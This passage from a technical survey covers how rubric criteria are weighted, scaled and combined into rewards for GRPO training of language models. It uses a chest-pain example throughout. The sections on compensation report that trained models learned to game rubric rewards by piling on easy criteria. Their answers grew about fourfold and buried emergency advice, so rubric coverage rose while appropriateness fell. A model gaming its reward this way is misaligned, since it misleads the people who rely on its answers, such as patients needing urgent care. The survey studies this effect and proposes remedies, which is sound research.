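| Source of weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA | JudgeBench | RM-Bench Chat | RewardBench Chat-Hard | RewardBench 2 Precise-IF | Average |
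|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 77.1 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 74.0 | 80.5 | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Numbers, asked once | 77.8 | 58.9 | 77.0 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Numbers, averaged over several requests | 78.0 | 60.1 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 81.0 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
| Importance levels | 78.2 | 60.4 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 81.6 | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| Pairwise, no consistency check | 78.2 | 60.1 | 76.0 | 74.5 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 74.0 |
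| Correlation-based | 78.0 | 61.0 | 77.2 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| ICW | 79.5 | 61.2 | 78.3 | 76.9 | 81.8 | 76.2 | 75.7 |

ICW came first in every case. On average, it scored 2.6 points above equal weights and one point above the correlation-based method, which lowers the weights of criteria whose verdicts rise and fall together. Asking a model once for numerical weights was hardly better than not weighting. Asking for labels worked better, and so did averaging several sets of numbers, which suggests that noise causes much of the problem with asking for numbers directly.

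The researchers chose $\alpha$ and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may make ICW look slightly better than it is. However, on the four benchmarks where they varied $\alpha$, every value they tried from 2 upwards beat the correlation-based method on average. The gain seems to depend on having the model compare one pair at a time. When it compared all the pairs in a single request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights. On Precise-IF, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, the single request still reached 75.5%. ICW's comparison prompt includes guidance to rank criteria tied to explicit instructions above general quality, and this guidance may account for most of the improvement on Precise-IF.

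The choice of judge can matter far more than the choice of weights. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 76.2% when Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite checked the criteria and 58.9% when GPT-4.1-mini did. ICW added about two points with each judge.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models with GRPO, changing only the weights. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, after a correction for answer length:

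| Source of weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.7 | 30.1 | 42.1 |
| Equal | 19.1 | 33.8 | 43.7 |
| Numbers, averaged over several requests | 22.7 | 36.2 | 45.1 |
| Correlation-based | 20.4 | 36.5 | 45.8 |
| ICW | 23.5 | 37.7 | 46.4 |

Across all measures on three benchmarks, ICW had the best result in 14 of 15 comparisons. The 3B model improved by 6.8 points with ICW and 2.4 with equal weights, which the paper reports as 41% and 14%. These gains are surprisingly large, because the judge during training was GPT-4.1-mini, and with that judge ICW's weights had improved accuracy on the six preference benchmarks by only about one point. Small improvements in ranking may add up over a training run. But GPT-4.1 both set the weights and graded the trained models, so its biases may have affected the results twice. The averaged numbers also came from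 GPT-4.1, so they are the fairer comparison. ICW's lead over them is 0.8 to 1.5 points, and the table has no error bars.

### Fitting the weights to human judgments

A developer who has answers that people have already graded can estimate the weights from those grades, usually with least squares, which finds the weights whose sums come closest to the human totals. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for 1,240 student answers to four chemistry questions. Their data included the teaching assistants' verdicts on each criterion and the total scores, but not how many points each criterion was worth. For three of the questions, the recovered weights were close to 1 or 2 points each and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores. For the fourth, they explained only 54%, partly because the assistants had given 13 students full marks without ticking any of the individual criteria. So regression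 can recover the graders' points scheme, good or bad, if they were actually adding up points.

Preferences between answers are easier to collect than scores, but each one gives less information about the weights. S meets the same criteria as P plus C4, so a preference for S over P shows only that C4 has a positive weight. A preference for P over Q is more useful, since it implies that C1 outweighs C2, C3 and C4 together. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in a model that writes weighted rubrics for emotionally supportive conversations. Training rewards the model when its rubric scores the preferred reply higher, but that alone doesn't ensure the weights reflect the kinds of support in that reply. The paper therefore adds a second reward based on how often the preferred reply uses each kind of support. This reward checks only the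 order of the weights, which is probably as much as such data can justify.

Yazdani and colleagues borrow a model from educational testing, called item response theory, in which each criterion has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. In its standard form, an answer of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta - b_j)}}.$$

A criterion has high discrimination when good answers nearly always meet it and bad ones nearly always miss it. Under this formula, the verdicts affect an answer's estimated quality only through the sum $\sum_j a_j s_j$, so the discriminations act as weights. In Yazdani and colleagues' system, a network predicts the discriminations from the prompt and the wording of the criterion. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 1.7 points higher over four datasets than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

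However, a criterion's discrimination can differ from its importance. The method assumes that all the criteria are signs of one underlying quality. If thorough answers often don't tell the user to go to hospital, C1 will look like a poor sign of that quality and get a low weight, although it is the criterion that matters most.

### Why equal weights often do well

There is an old argument that setting weights carefully is mostly unnecessary. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), reviewed research on predicting outcomes such as a graduate student's grades from a few numbers. Regression formulas predicted better than expert intuition, and so did formulas with unoptimized weights. Dawes called equal weighting "quite robust" for such predictions. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells Dawes's best-known example, which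 subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they have sex. The result was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones.

*Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) cites Daniel Kahneman's summary of the finding that equal weights are likely to predict new cases about as accurately as the regression that was optimal for the original sample. Equal weights don't fit chance patterns in that sample, as regression weights do, because they aren't estimated from it.

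There is also a mathematical reason, which goes back to Samuel Wilks's 1938 paper *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables when there is no dependent variable*. A simplified case shows how it works. Suppose $m$ criteria all vary equally across answers, and each pair of criteria has correlation $r$. Let $c$ be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The correlation between the weighted sum and the equally weighted sum is then

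$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - r + rm}{1 - r + rm + (1 - r)c^2}}.$$

For the five positive weights in the chest-pain rubric, $c^2$ is about 0.32. If $r$ is 0.3, the two sums have a correlation of 0.95. With 30 criteria and equally uneven weights, the correlation rises to 0.99, so the weights hardly matter. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation between the sums is 0.87 for any number of criteria.

The results for rubrics partly agree with this. In Yang and colleagues' tests, equal weights came within three points of the best method on average, though they were 4.2 points behind it on Precise-IF. When Gunjal and colleagues hid the weights from an implicit judge, the trained model did no worse.

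But the argument depends on criteria that tend to rise and fall together, and in the chest-pain group C1 tends to fall when the others rise. Across the four answers, its correlation is −0.58 with both C2 and C3 and −0.33 with C4. Answers to a single prompt may often involve trade-offs like this, since a model that uses more words on explanation has fewer left for a clear instruction. Dawes was also predicting an outcome from several partial signs of it, whereas telling a person with a possible heart attack to get help is closer to being the outcome itself. Such prompts may be rare in a benchmark, so average accuracy can look fine even when the ranking is wrong on them.

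### When one criterion should dominate

To outweigh all the others combined, a criterion needs more than half of the total positive weight. In the chest-pain rubric, C2 to C5 add up to 7. The table shows the raw sums as C1's weight rises and everything else stays the same.

| Weight of C1 | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 9 | 7 | 11 | 11 |

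P beats Q once C1 is worth more than 6, because P also earns a point for tone. A curt answer that just tells the user to go to hospital beats Q only if C1 is worth more than 7. Raising the weight from 5 to 8 swaps the advantages of P and Q, so P's becomes −0.30 and Q's becomes −1.51.

The essential criterion needs a much larger weight in a longer rubric. If the 29 other criteria are worth 2 points each, it must be worth more than 58 points to outweigh them combined, which a scale that stops at 10 doesn't allow.

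Very large weights have their own drawback. If C1 were worth 50, P would get an advantage of 0.51 and R and S 0.61 each, so training would hardly distinguish a bare instruction from a fuller answer until nearly every answer in the group met C1. Any finite weight also only raises the number of points from other criteria needed to make up for missing C1.

Raising the weight of C1 also doesn't change the gap between R and S, since both meet it. For S to score higher than R, the penalty for the unsafe dose must be larger than 4. For R to score lower than Q, the penalty must be larger than the weight of C1. If a developer raises that weight to 8 to protect patients from Q's omission, the penalty must be more than 8 for recommending a dangerous dose to count as the worse mistake.

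## Putting criterion scores on a common scale

Equal weights give criteria equal influence only if their scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose C1 and C4 have the same weight, but the judge's scores run from 0 to 1 on C1 and only from 0.4 to 0.6 on C4. C1 can then change an answer's total by five times as much as C4 can. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, describes the same problem for rewards in general, where the parts that vary most can dominate a weighted sum whatever weights the developer chose.

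### Four kinds of score

The yes/no score used so far is easy to check, but it discards how sure the judge was and produces many ties. With five equally weighted criteria, only six totals are possible.

Graded levels add some detail. *PAPO* (2026) gives a mathematical solution 0 if its reasoning is fatally flawed, 0.5 if it is largely correct and 1 if it is fully correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels for answers to questions about images, but uses ordinary code where a criterion allows it. Finer scores can still bunch together. If code scores a text by its similarity to the correct one, versions with one mistake and with ten can both score above 0.9.

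The other two kinds come from inside the judge. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so software can ask for a "yes" or "no" and read off both probabilities. The score can be the probability of "yes", or it can be the log-odds,

$$D = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

which is zero when the judge is evenly split. The table shows four verdicts on each scale.

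| Probability of "yes" | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds | 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

The last two verdicts have almost the same probability, but their log-odds differ by more than those of the first two. Log-odds also have no upper limit, so one extremely confident verdict can outweigh several ordinary ones.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* compares three of these scores on two datasets. PointRubric has true labels for every criterion. RubricHub-6 has 565 prompts with 16 criteria and six answers each, but its labels come from models. The correct ranking orders answers by how many criteria they truly meet, and the paper reports the percentage of groups in which the reward ranks every pair correctly.

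| Score | PointRubric, Mistral-7B | PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 31.41 | 62.83 | 2.30 | 17.17 |
| Probability | 74.58 | 85.13 | 13.45 | 36.11 |
| Log-odds | 75.30 | 84.89 | 14.87 | 36.99 |

This measure penalizes yes/no scores heavily, because a single tie between answers that should differ makes the whole group count as a failure. When the task was only to pick the best answer in each PointRubric group, yes/no scores from Qwen reached 95.0% and log-odds reached 96.2%.

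Probabilities did about as well as log-odds, which is a little surprising because between 57% and 94% of them were below 0.02 or above 0.98. Adding such probabilities is nearly the same as counting "yes" verdicts, and their small differences from 0 or 1 mostly break ties. When the better answer had received fewer "yes" verdicts than the worse one, adding probabilities ranked the pair correctly at most 15% of the time.

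### Reward gain

Even a judge that is always right can favor some criteria over others, because it may be much more confident about them. The reward gain of criterion $k$ measures this:

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[D_k \mid \text{not met}].$$

A criterion's gain $\Delta_k$ is the judge's average score on answers that meet the criterion minus its average score on answers that don't. A criterion with importance weight $w_k$ therefore has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$. With Mistral-7B's log-odds on PointRubric, the gains averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so equal weights gave the criteria far from equal influence.

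Take Q and S from the chest-pain example and look only at C1 to C3, the positive criteria on which they differ. Suppose the judge gives these log-odds:

| | C1: emergency care | C2: names causes | C3: explains causes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | −5 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| S | 14 | −3 | −4 | 2.33 |

All six verdicts are correct. Q meets two of the criteria and S meets only one, but S has the higher mean because the judge's confidence on C1 is so high.

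To see where the difference comes from, write each score as

$$D_{ik} = a_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}.$$

Here $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if answer $i$ truly meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, $a_k$ is the judge's average score on answers that don't meet it, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the residual, the amount by which this score differs from the judge's average for answers of that kind. When we subtract one answer's mean score from another's, the $a_k$ cancel. If we then write each gain as the average gain $\bar\Delta$ plus a deviation from it, the difference splits into three parts:

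$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(n_i - n_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}},$$

where $K$ is the number of criteria and $n_i$ the number that answer $i$ meets.

For Q and S, the gains are 19, 7 and 7, and their average is 11. The base signal favors Q by 11/3, or 3.67. The gain imbalance is (−4 − 4 − 8)/3, or −5.33. The residual is zero because each side of every criterion has only one answer. The total is −1.67, so S wins.

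S won because C1 was easy for the judge to verify, which is unrelated to how much C1 matters. Many readers will still prefer that result, since S tells the user to go to hospital. But if the judge had been hesitant about C1 and emphatic about C2, the imbalance would have helped Q.

In the PointRubric experiment, log-odds from Mistral-7B correctly ordered 99.00% of pairs when the imbalance favored the better answer and 86.44% when it favored the worse one. Replacing each score with $(D_{ik} - a_k)/\Delta_k$ removes the imbalance by giving every criterion a gain of exactly 1, but it lowered exact-ranking accuracy from 75.30% to 70.26%. With Qwen on RubricHub-6, accuracy fell from 36.99% to 21.95%. This rescaling used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have during training.

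But dividing by the gain also rescales the residuals. Suppose the judge's score on an answer is off by 2. On a criterion with a gain of 10, the error shrinks to 0.2, a fifth of what meeting the criterion is worth. On a criterion with a gain of 1, the error stays at 2 and counts as much as meeting two criteria. Equalizing the gains therefore gives more influence to the criteria that the judge is worst at checking.

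### Dual-Center Clipping

The same paper proposes limiting extreme scores and leaving the rest alone. Its method, Dual-Center Clipping, needs no labels and works on one rollout group at a time:

1. Put all the log-odds for the group, from every answer and every criterion, into one sorted list.
2. Try every place to cut the list into a low part and a high part. For each cut, find the median of each part and add up the distances of all the scores from their own part's median.
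3. Keep the cut with the smallest total. Its two medians, $c_-$ and $c_+$, are the limits.
4. Raise any score below $c_-$ to $c_-$ and lower any score above $c_+$ to $c_+$.
5. Take the weighted mean as usual.

The six scores for Q and S sort into −5, −4, −3, 3, 4, 14. The best cut is in the middle, and the two halves have medians of −4 and 4. Clipping to that range lowers S's 14 to 4 and raises Q's −5 to −4, so Q now wins by 1 to −1. With equal weights that is correct, since Q meets more criteria. With the rubric's own weights of 5, 2 and 2, S still wins by 0.67 to −0.67, but this time because the developer gave C1 more weight.

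Clipping raised exact-ranking accuracy over plain log-odds in all four settings. On PointRubric it rose from 75.30% to 77.22% with Mistral-7B and from 84.89% to 85.37% with Qwen. On RubricHub-6 it rose from 14.87% to 16.11% with Mistral-7B and from 36.99% to 42.12% with Qwen. Most of these gains are small, and on PointRubric's separate test split, with Qwen as the judge and equal weights, plain log-odds scored slightly higher than clipping (81.57% compared with 81.00%). The lower limit seems to add little, since clipping only from above ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for the full method.

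The training results are stronger. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria, using Qwen as the judge and repeating each run with three random seeds. These are the average scores on WritingBench, a writing test that a separate model grades:

| Reward | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| Before training | 43.32 |
| Log-odds | 45.83 |
| Probability | 48.53 |
| Dual-Center Clipping | 52.24 |

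The standard deviations over the three seeds were all below 0.5, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Probabilities clearly beat log-odds here, although they had ranked answers no better. This may be because GRPO also uses the distances between rewards, which a single extreme log-odds score can stretch without changing their order. The experiment didn't test yes/no scores or clipping only from above, so we can't tell how much of the gain a simpler rule would have achieved.

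### Normalizing each criterion within the group

Another approach is to give every criterion the same spread within the rollout group. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, do this by applying GRPO's normalization to each reward separately and then adding the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}_k}{\text{std}_k}.$$

The mean and standard deviation are for reward $k$ across the group. A second normalization, across the whole training batch, keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards.

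Liu and colleagues wanted to preserve differences that GRPO discards. Suppose there are two answers and two yes/no rewards, and the first answer earns neither. GRPO gives the pair advantages of −1 and 1 whether the second answer earns one reward or both. Normalizing each reward separately gives −1 and 1 if the second answer earns one reward and −2 and 2 if it earns both, before the batch step. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, shows algebraically that the method can also give different advantages to answers whose weighted totals are equal.

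Normalizing separately also changes how much each criterion counts, depending on how many answers meet it. If a fraction $p$ of the group meets a yes/no criterion, each of those answers gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. In a group of eight this gives:

| Answers that meet the criterion | Those that meet it | Those that don't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 3.02 |
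| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 3.02 |

Rare successes and rare failures therefore gain weight. The effect is greater in larger groups. If only one answer in a group of 64 meets a criterion, it gets +7.94. (Dividing by $G-1$ in the standard deviation would turn 2.65 into 2.47 and 1.00 into 0.94.)

This rescaling breaks the tie between R and S in the chest-pain group, with the original weights. The advantages become −1.24 for P, −0.65 for Q, 0.61 for R and 1.29 for S. S beats R because only one answer in four recommends the unsafe dose, while two in four name and explain the causes, so the penalty gains weight relative to C2 and C3. R and S would have tied again if half the group had recommended the dose, but the importance of an unsafe dose shouldn't depend on how many other answers recommend one.

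Like equalizing the gains, separate normalization divides by a number that may be small. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of training for agents, proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's update grows as the variance of a prompt's rewards shrinks, other things being equal. Similar arithmetic applies to a single criterion. If all eight answers meet it but the judge wrongly fails one, that answer gets a normalized score of −2.65, whereas correct verdicts would have given every answer zero. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same answers three times and found that 1.27% of its verdicts differed from the majority. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about one in ten criteria that all eight answers meet would have at least one false failure.

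Some schemes limit these side effects. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) groups the criteria into dimensions, takes the weighted mean score within each, and normalizes those means instead of the individual criterion scores. Each dimension on which the answers differ then has equal influence, however many criteria it contains.

Yu and colleagues stretch each criterion's scores to fill a range that depends on whether the answers passed. With a pass mark of 0.5, scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98 become 0.50, 0.81 and 1, which enlarges the small differences between them. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so the best answer in a failing group doesn't get full credit.

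Liu and colleagues tested their method against GRPO on three tasks. In tool use, averaged over five runs, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation produced no correctly formatted output.

In mathematics, models earned rewards for correct answers and for answers within a length limit. One model scored 29.4% on the AIME competition with the new method and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, when more than 90% of its answers were too long, so the new method mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that came with shorter answers. In programming, with three rewards, models trained with either method passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with the new method produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

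There were never more than three of these rewards, and programs checked all of them, so the results don't show how well the method would work with 30 criteria and a judge that makes mistakes.

### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues also take rarity into account, but they treat the verdicts as evidence about an answer's overall quality and use the estimated quality as the reward. In the logistic form of item response theory described earlier, a criterion's difficulty has no effect on how the answers rank. Their system therefore uses a different curve. An answer of quality $\theta$ meets criterion $j$ with probability

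$$\Phi\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are again the criterion's discrimination and difficulty. The system assumes in advance that most answers are near average quality, and then finds the value of $\theta$ that best explains all the verdicts together.

Under this curve, an unexpected verdict counts for more. If an answer of a given quality has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, meeting it is nine times as strong evidence as failing it. With a 90% chance, failing is the stronger evidence by the same factor.

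Suppose a rubric has only C4 (warning signs) and C5 (tone), both with discrimination 1, and that C4 is hard ($b = 2$) and C5 is easy ($b = 0$). A curt answer that lists the warning signs gets an estimated quality of about 0.62, and a kind answer that omits them gets 0.43. Equal weights would give both answers the same score. Meeting an extra criterion always raises the estimate.

The same network predicts both the discriminations and the difficulties, so the method can handle rubrics it has never seen. At each training step, the system estimates the quality of the new answers, then adjusts the network so that its predictions better fit the verdicts on those answers. Compared with a weighted mean, the new reward reduced the share of tied pairs in groups of eight from 5.8% to 3.6% on medical prompts and from 20.6% to 19.1% on scientific ones.

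The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and measured the percentage of criteria that its answers met.

| Reward | Average over four datasets |
|---|---|
| Before training | 71.0 |
| Weighted mean | 73.4 |
| Estimated quality, network fixed | 74.6 |
| Estimated quality, network updated during training | 75.1 |

On the medical and scientific prompts, the model improved most on criteria it had often missed. In seven of the eight difficulty bands, it scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than the model trained on the weighted mean. Its answers were also shorter, so it didn't meet more criteria just by writing more.

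However, the researchers trained each model only once per condition, and the advantage nearly disappeared with other models. The new reward was 0.2 points behind the weighted mean on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 ahead on Llama-3.1-8B. The overall gain may therefore be specific to the first model or partly due to chance.

The reduction in judging may be more useful in practice. The system can predict which criteria would be most informative about the current answers, so the judge can evaluate only those. With half the criteria judged, the 4-billion-parameter model scored within 0.1 points of one trained on a weighted mean of all of them. Each training step on the medical and scientific prompts also took about a quarter less time than with full judging.

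When errors were deliberately added to the judge's verdicts on only some of the criteria, the method's estimated quality stayed closer to the correct advantages than a plain count of the criteria met. The plain count did slightly better when the errors were spread evenly over all the criteria, or when the judge was made more lenient toward longer answers.

The method needs all the criteria to reflect one quality. It also assumes that verdicts are independent once we know an answer's quality, which didn't fully hold for similarly worded criteria.

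## When easy criteria make up for a missed essential one

Q never tells the user to go to hospital, but it still scores higher than P under the weighted mean, because its six points for causes and warning signs outweigh the five it lost on C1. This is called compensation, because points on some criteria make up for failure on another. It produces a bad ranking in this one rollout group, and over hundreds of training steps it can change the kind of answer the model writes.

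### Why the easy criteria come first

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains how this could happen. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion $j$. Leaving aside the clip, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_j w_j p_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}.$$

Each criterion therefore pays a fixed rate. On the chest-pain rubric, raising $p_j$ by ten percentage points adds 0.042 for C1 and 0.017 for C4, whatever else the answer contains. The argument then goes:

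1. Under a weighted mean, a given increase in the probability of meeting a criterion earns the same amount however hard it was to achieve.
2. Criteria with similar weights can differ greatly in difficulty. Almost any model can remind a patient to drink water, but judging how urgent a case is takes clinical reasoning.
3. Training favors whatever raises the expected reward most easily.
4. So the model learns the easy criteria first, and the reward gives it no reason to prefer the hard ones.

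The paper describes this as an argument about the objective, not a proof of where the optimizer ends up. A model that met every criterion would still get the highest reward, so a sum never rewards missing an essential one. The argument explains why a model might be slow to learn the essential criteria. The model would get worse at them only if the material that earns the easy points also made them harder to meet, for instance by burying the important advice.

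The third premise is also only a rough description of GRPO, which reinforces whole answers and can't raise one probability at a time. Adding up the advantages of the answers that meet a criterion shows how strongly GRPO favors it. In the chest-pain group, with the weighted mean, the total is 0.30 for C1 (sending the user to hospital) and 1.51 for C4 (listing warning signs). GRPO therefore reinforces C4 five times as strongly as C1, although C1 has two and a half times the weight. The total for recommending the unsafe dose is +0.90, because the only answer that recommends it, R, does well on everything else.

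*CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls a criterion suppressed if this total is negative, or if it is zero and at most half the group meets the criterion. In the paper's example, four answers have rewards of 6, 4, 4 and 3, and only the two with a reward of 4 meet a certain one-point criterion. Both have advantages of −0.23, so training discourages something the rubric asks for. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on Gunjal and colleagues' medical prompts, more than a quarter of samples throughout training had a suppressed criterion. A criterion that no answer in the group meets gets no signal, and this is most likely to happen with hard criteria.

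### Coverage rises and appropriateness falls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the argument by training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. Each domain had its own model, trained using RubricHub for medicine, writing and dialogue, and Gunjal and colleagues' prompts for science. Doubao-mini was the judge during training and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the evaluation. Each main run was repeated with three random seeds.

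The medical models received two scores. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. These criteria cover whether the answer gets the main decision right for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

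Training the 4B model on the weighted mean raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. With the 8B model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early in a repeat of the 4B runs, where appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8.

The trained model's answers also grew from an average of 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One criterion was that an emergency referral shouldn't be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care. In another answer, the advice to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. So the trained model may often reach the right decision but put it where a worried reader won't find it.

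These are an AI judge's scores, and the size of the fall depends on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 according to GPT-5.6-luna and 8 according to Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. On HealthBench's test of agreement with physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna also compared pairs of answers without a rubric. Among pairs with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna chose it 94% of the time.

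### Editing answers before training

If the reward favors the wrong things, that should be visible without training a model. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to mimic what trained models do, then rescored them with the weighted mean.

| Edit | Change in reward (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the rubric without analyzing it | +7.3 |
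| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 |

The change in reward from paraphrasing gives a rough idea of the noise. Adding the needless test or deleting the key recommendation changed the reward by no more than that, but naming an item changed it by more. An answer that drops its key recommendation and mentions one more medical term therefore scores higher. This is good evidence about the incentive, though it can't show how much the incentive will affect the model during training.

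### Groups that must hold together

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, relies on the idea that clinical protocols have phases, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where the patient should go. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow these phases. Each is a conjunctive group, which earns credit only if all its criteria hold. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer meets positive criterion $i$, or avoids the fault in penalty criterion $i$, and 0 otherwise. If $B_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $W_k$ the total size of their weights and $W$ the total for the whole rubric, the reward is

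$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in B_k} q_i .$$

The product is 1 if every criterion in the group holds and 0 otherwise.

For the chest-pain rubric, we could put emergency care and avoiding the unsafe dose in one group, the three criteria on causes and warning signs in another, and tone in a third.

| Group | Weight | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 and C6: urgent and safe advice | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
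| C2, C3 and C4: explanation | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C5: tone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

P now beats Q and S beats R. But S gets nothing for its warning signs because it doesn't explain the causes, so it ties with P. The grouping can matter as much as the weights. If we move C4 into the first group, S leads with 0.75, Q and R each get 0.31, and P comes last with 0.06 because it leaves out the warning signs.

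Grouping also changes what a criterion pays. Suppose the model complies with each criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. For a criterion in group $k$, the expected reward then rises with $p_i$ at a rate of

$$\frac{W_k}{W} \prod_{j \in B_k,\, j \neq i} p_j .$$

Satisfying a criterion adds reward in proportion to the chance that the model also satisfies the rest of its group. In a group of three, if the model independently satisfies each of the other two 20% of the time, going from never to always satisfying the third adds 4% of the group's weight on average. If it satisfies each of them 90% of the time, the change adds 81%. This removes most of the reward for satisfying easy criteria in isolation. It also removes most of the reward for satisfying a hard, essential criterion in a group that the model usually fails, which could slow learning at the start.

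In practice, the language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short paragraph and the judge gives one verdict on it, so no code multiplies separate verdicts. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes the group score zero regardless of what else the answer contains. These clauses cover faults that the original criteria don't mention, such as delaying urgent care.

One training prompt came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. An answer that fails only this group still gets 174/233, or 0.75, because ProRubric adds up the weights of the groups that pass. Preventing this would require a veto over the whole reward or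 a rule about which criteria depend on others, as in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026).

Under ProRubric, the needless test in the editing experiment lowered the score by 5.8 points, and naming an item raised it by 2.2, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

### Which changes helped

The 4B model trained with ProRubric reached 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. To find out why, the researchers varied one thing at a time. In the table, "grouped, same wording" means the judge saw the original criteria in ProRubric's groups and had to decide whether all of them held.

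| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted mean | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Implicit aggregation, same wording | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
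| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Weighted mean, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted mean, revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |

With the wording fixed, grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted mean had lost, and implicit aggregation recovered 10.7. Results at 8B were similar. The aggregation rule therefore seems to cause a substantial part of the loss, but well over half of the loss remains under every rule in the table.

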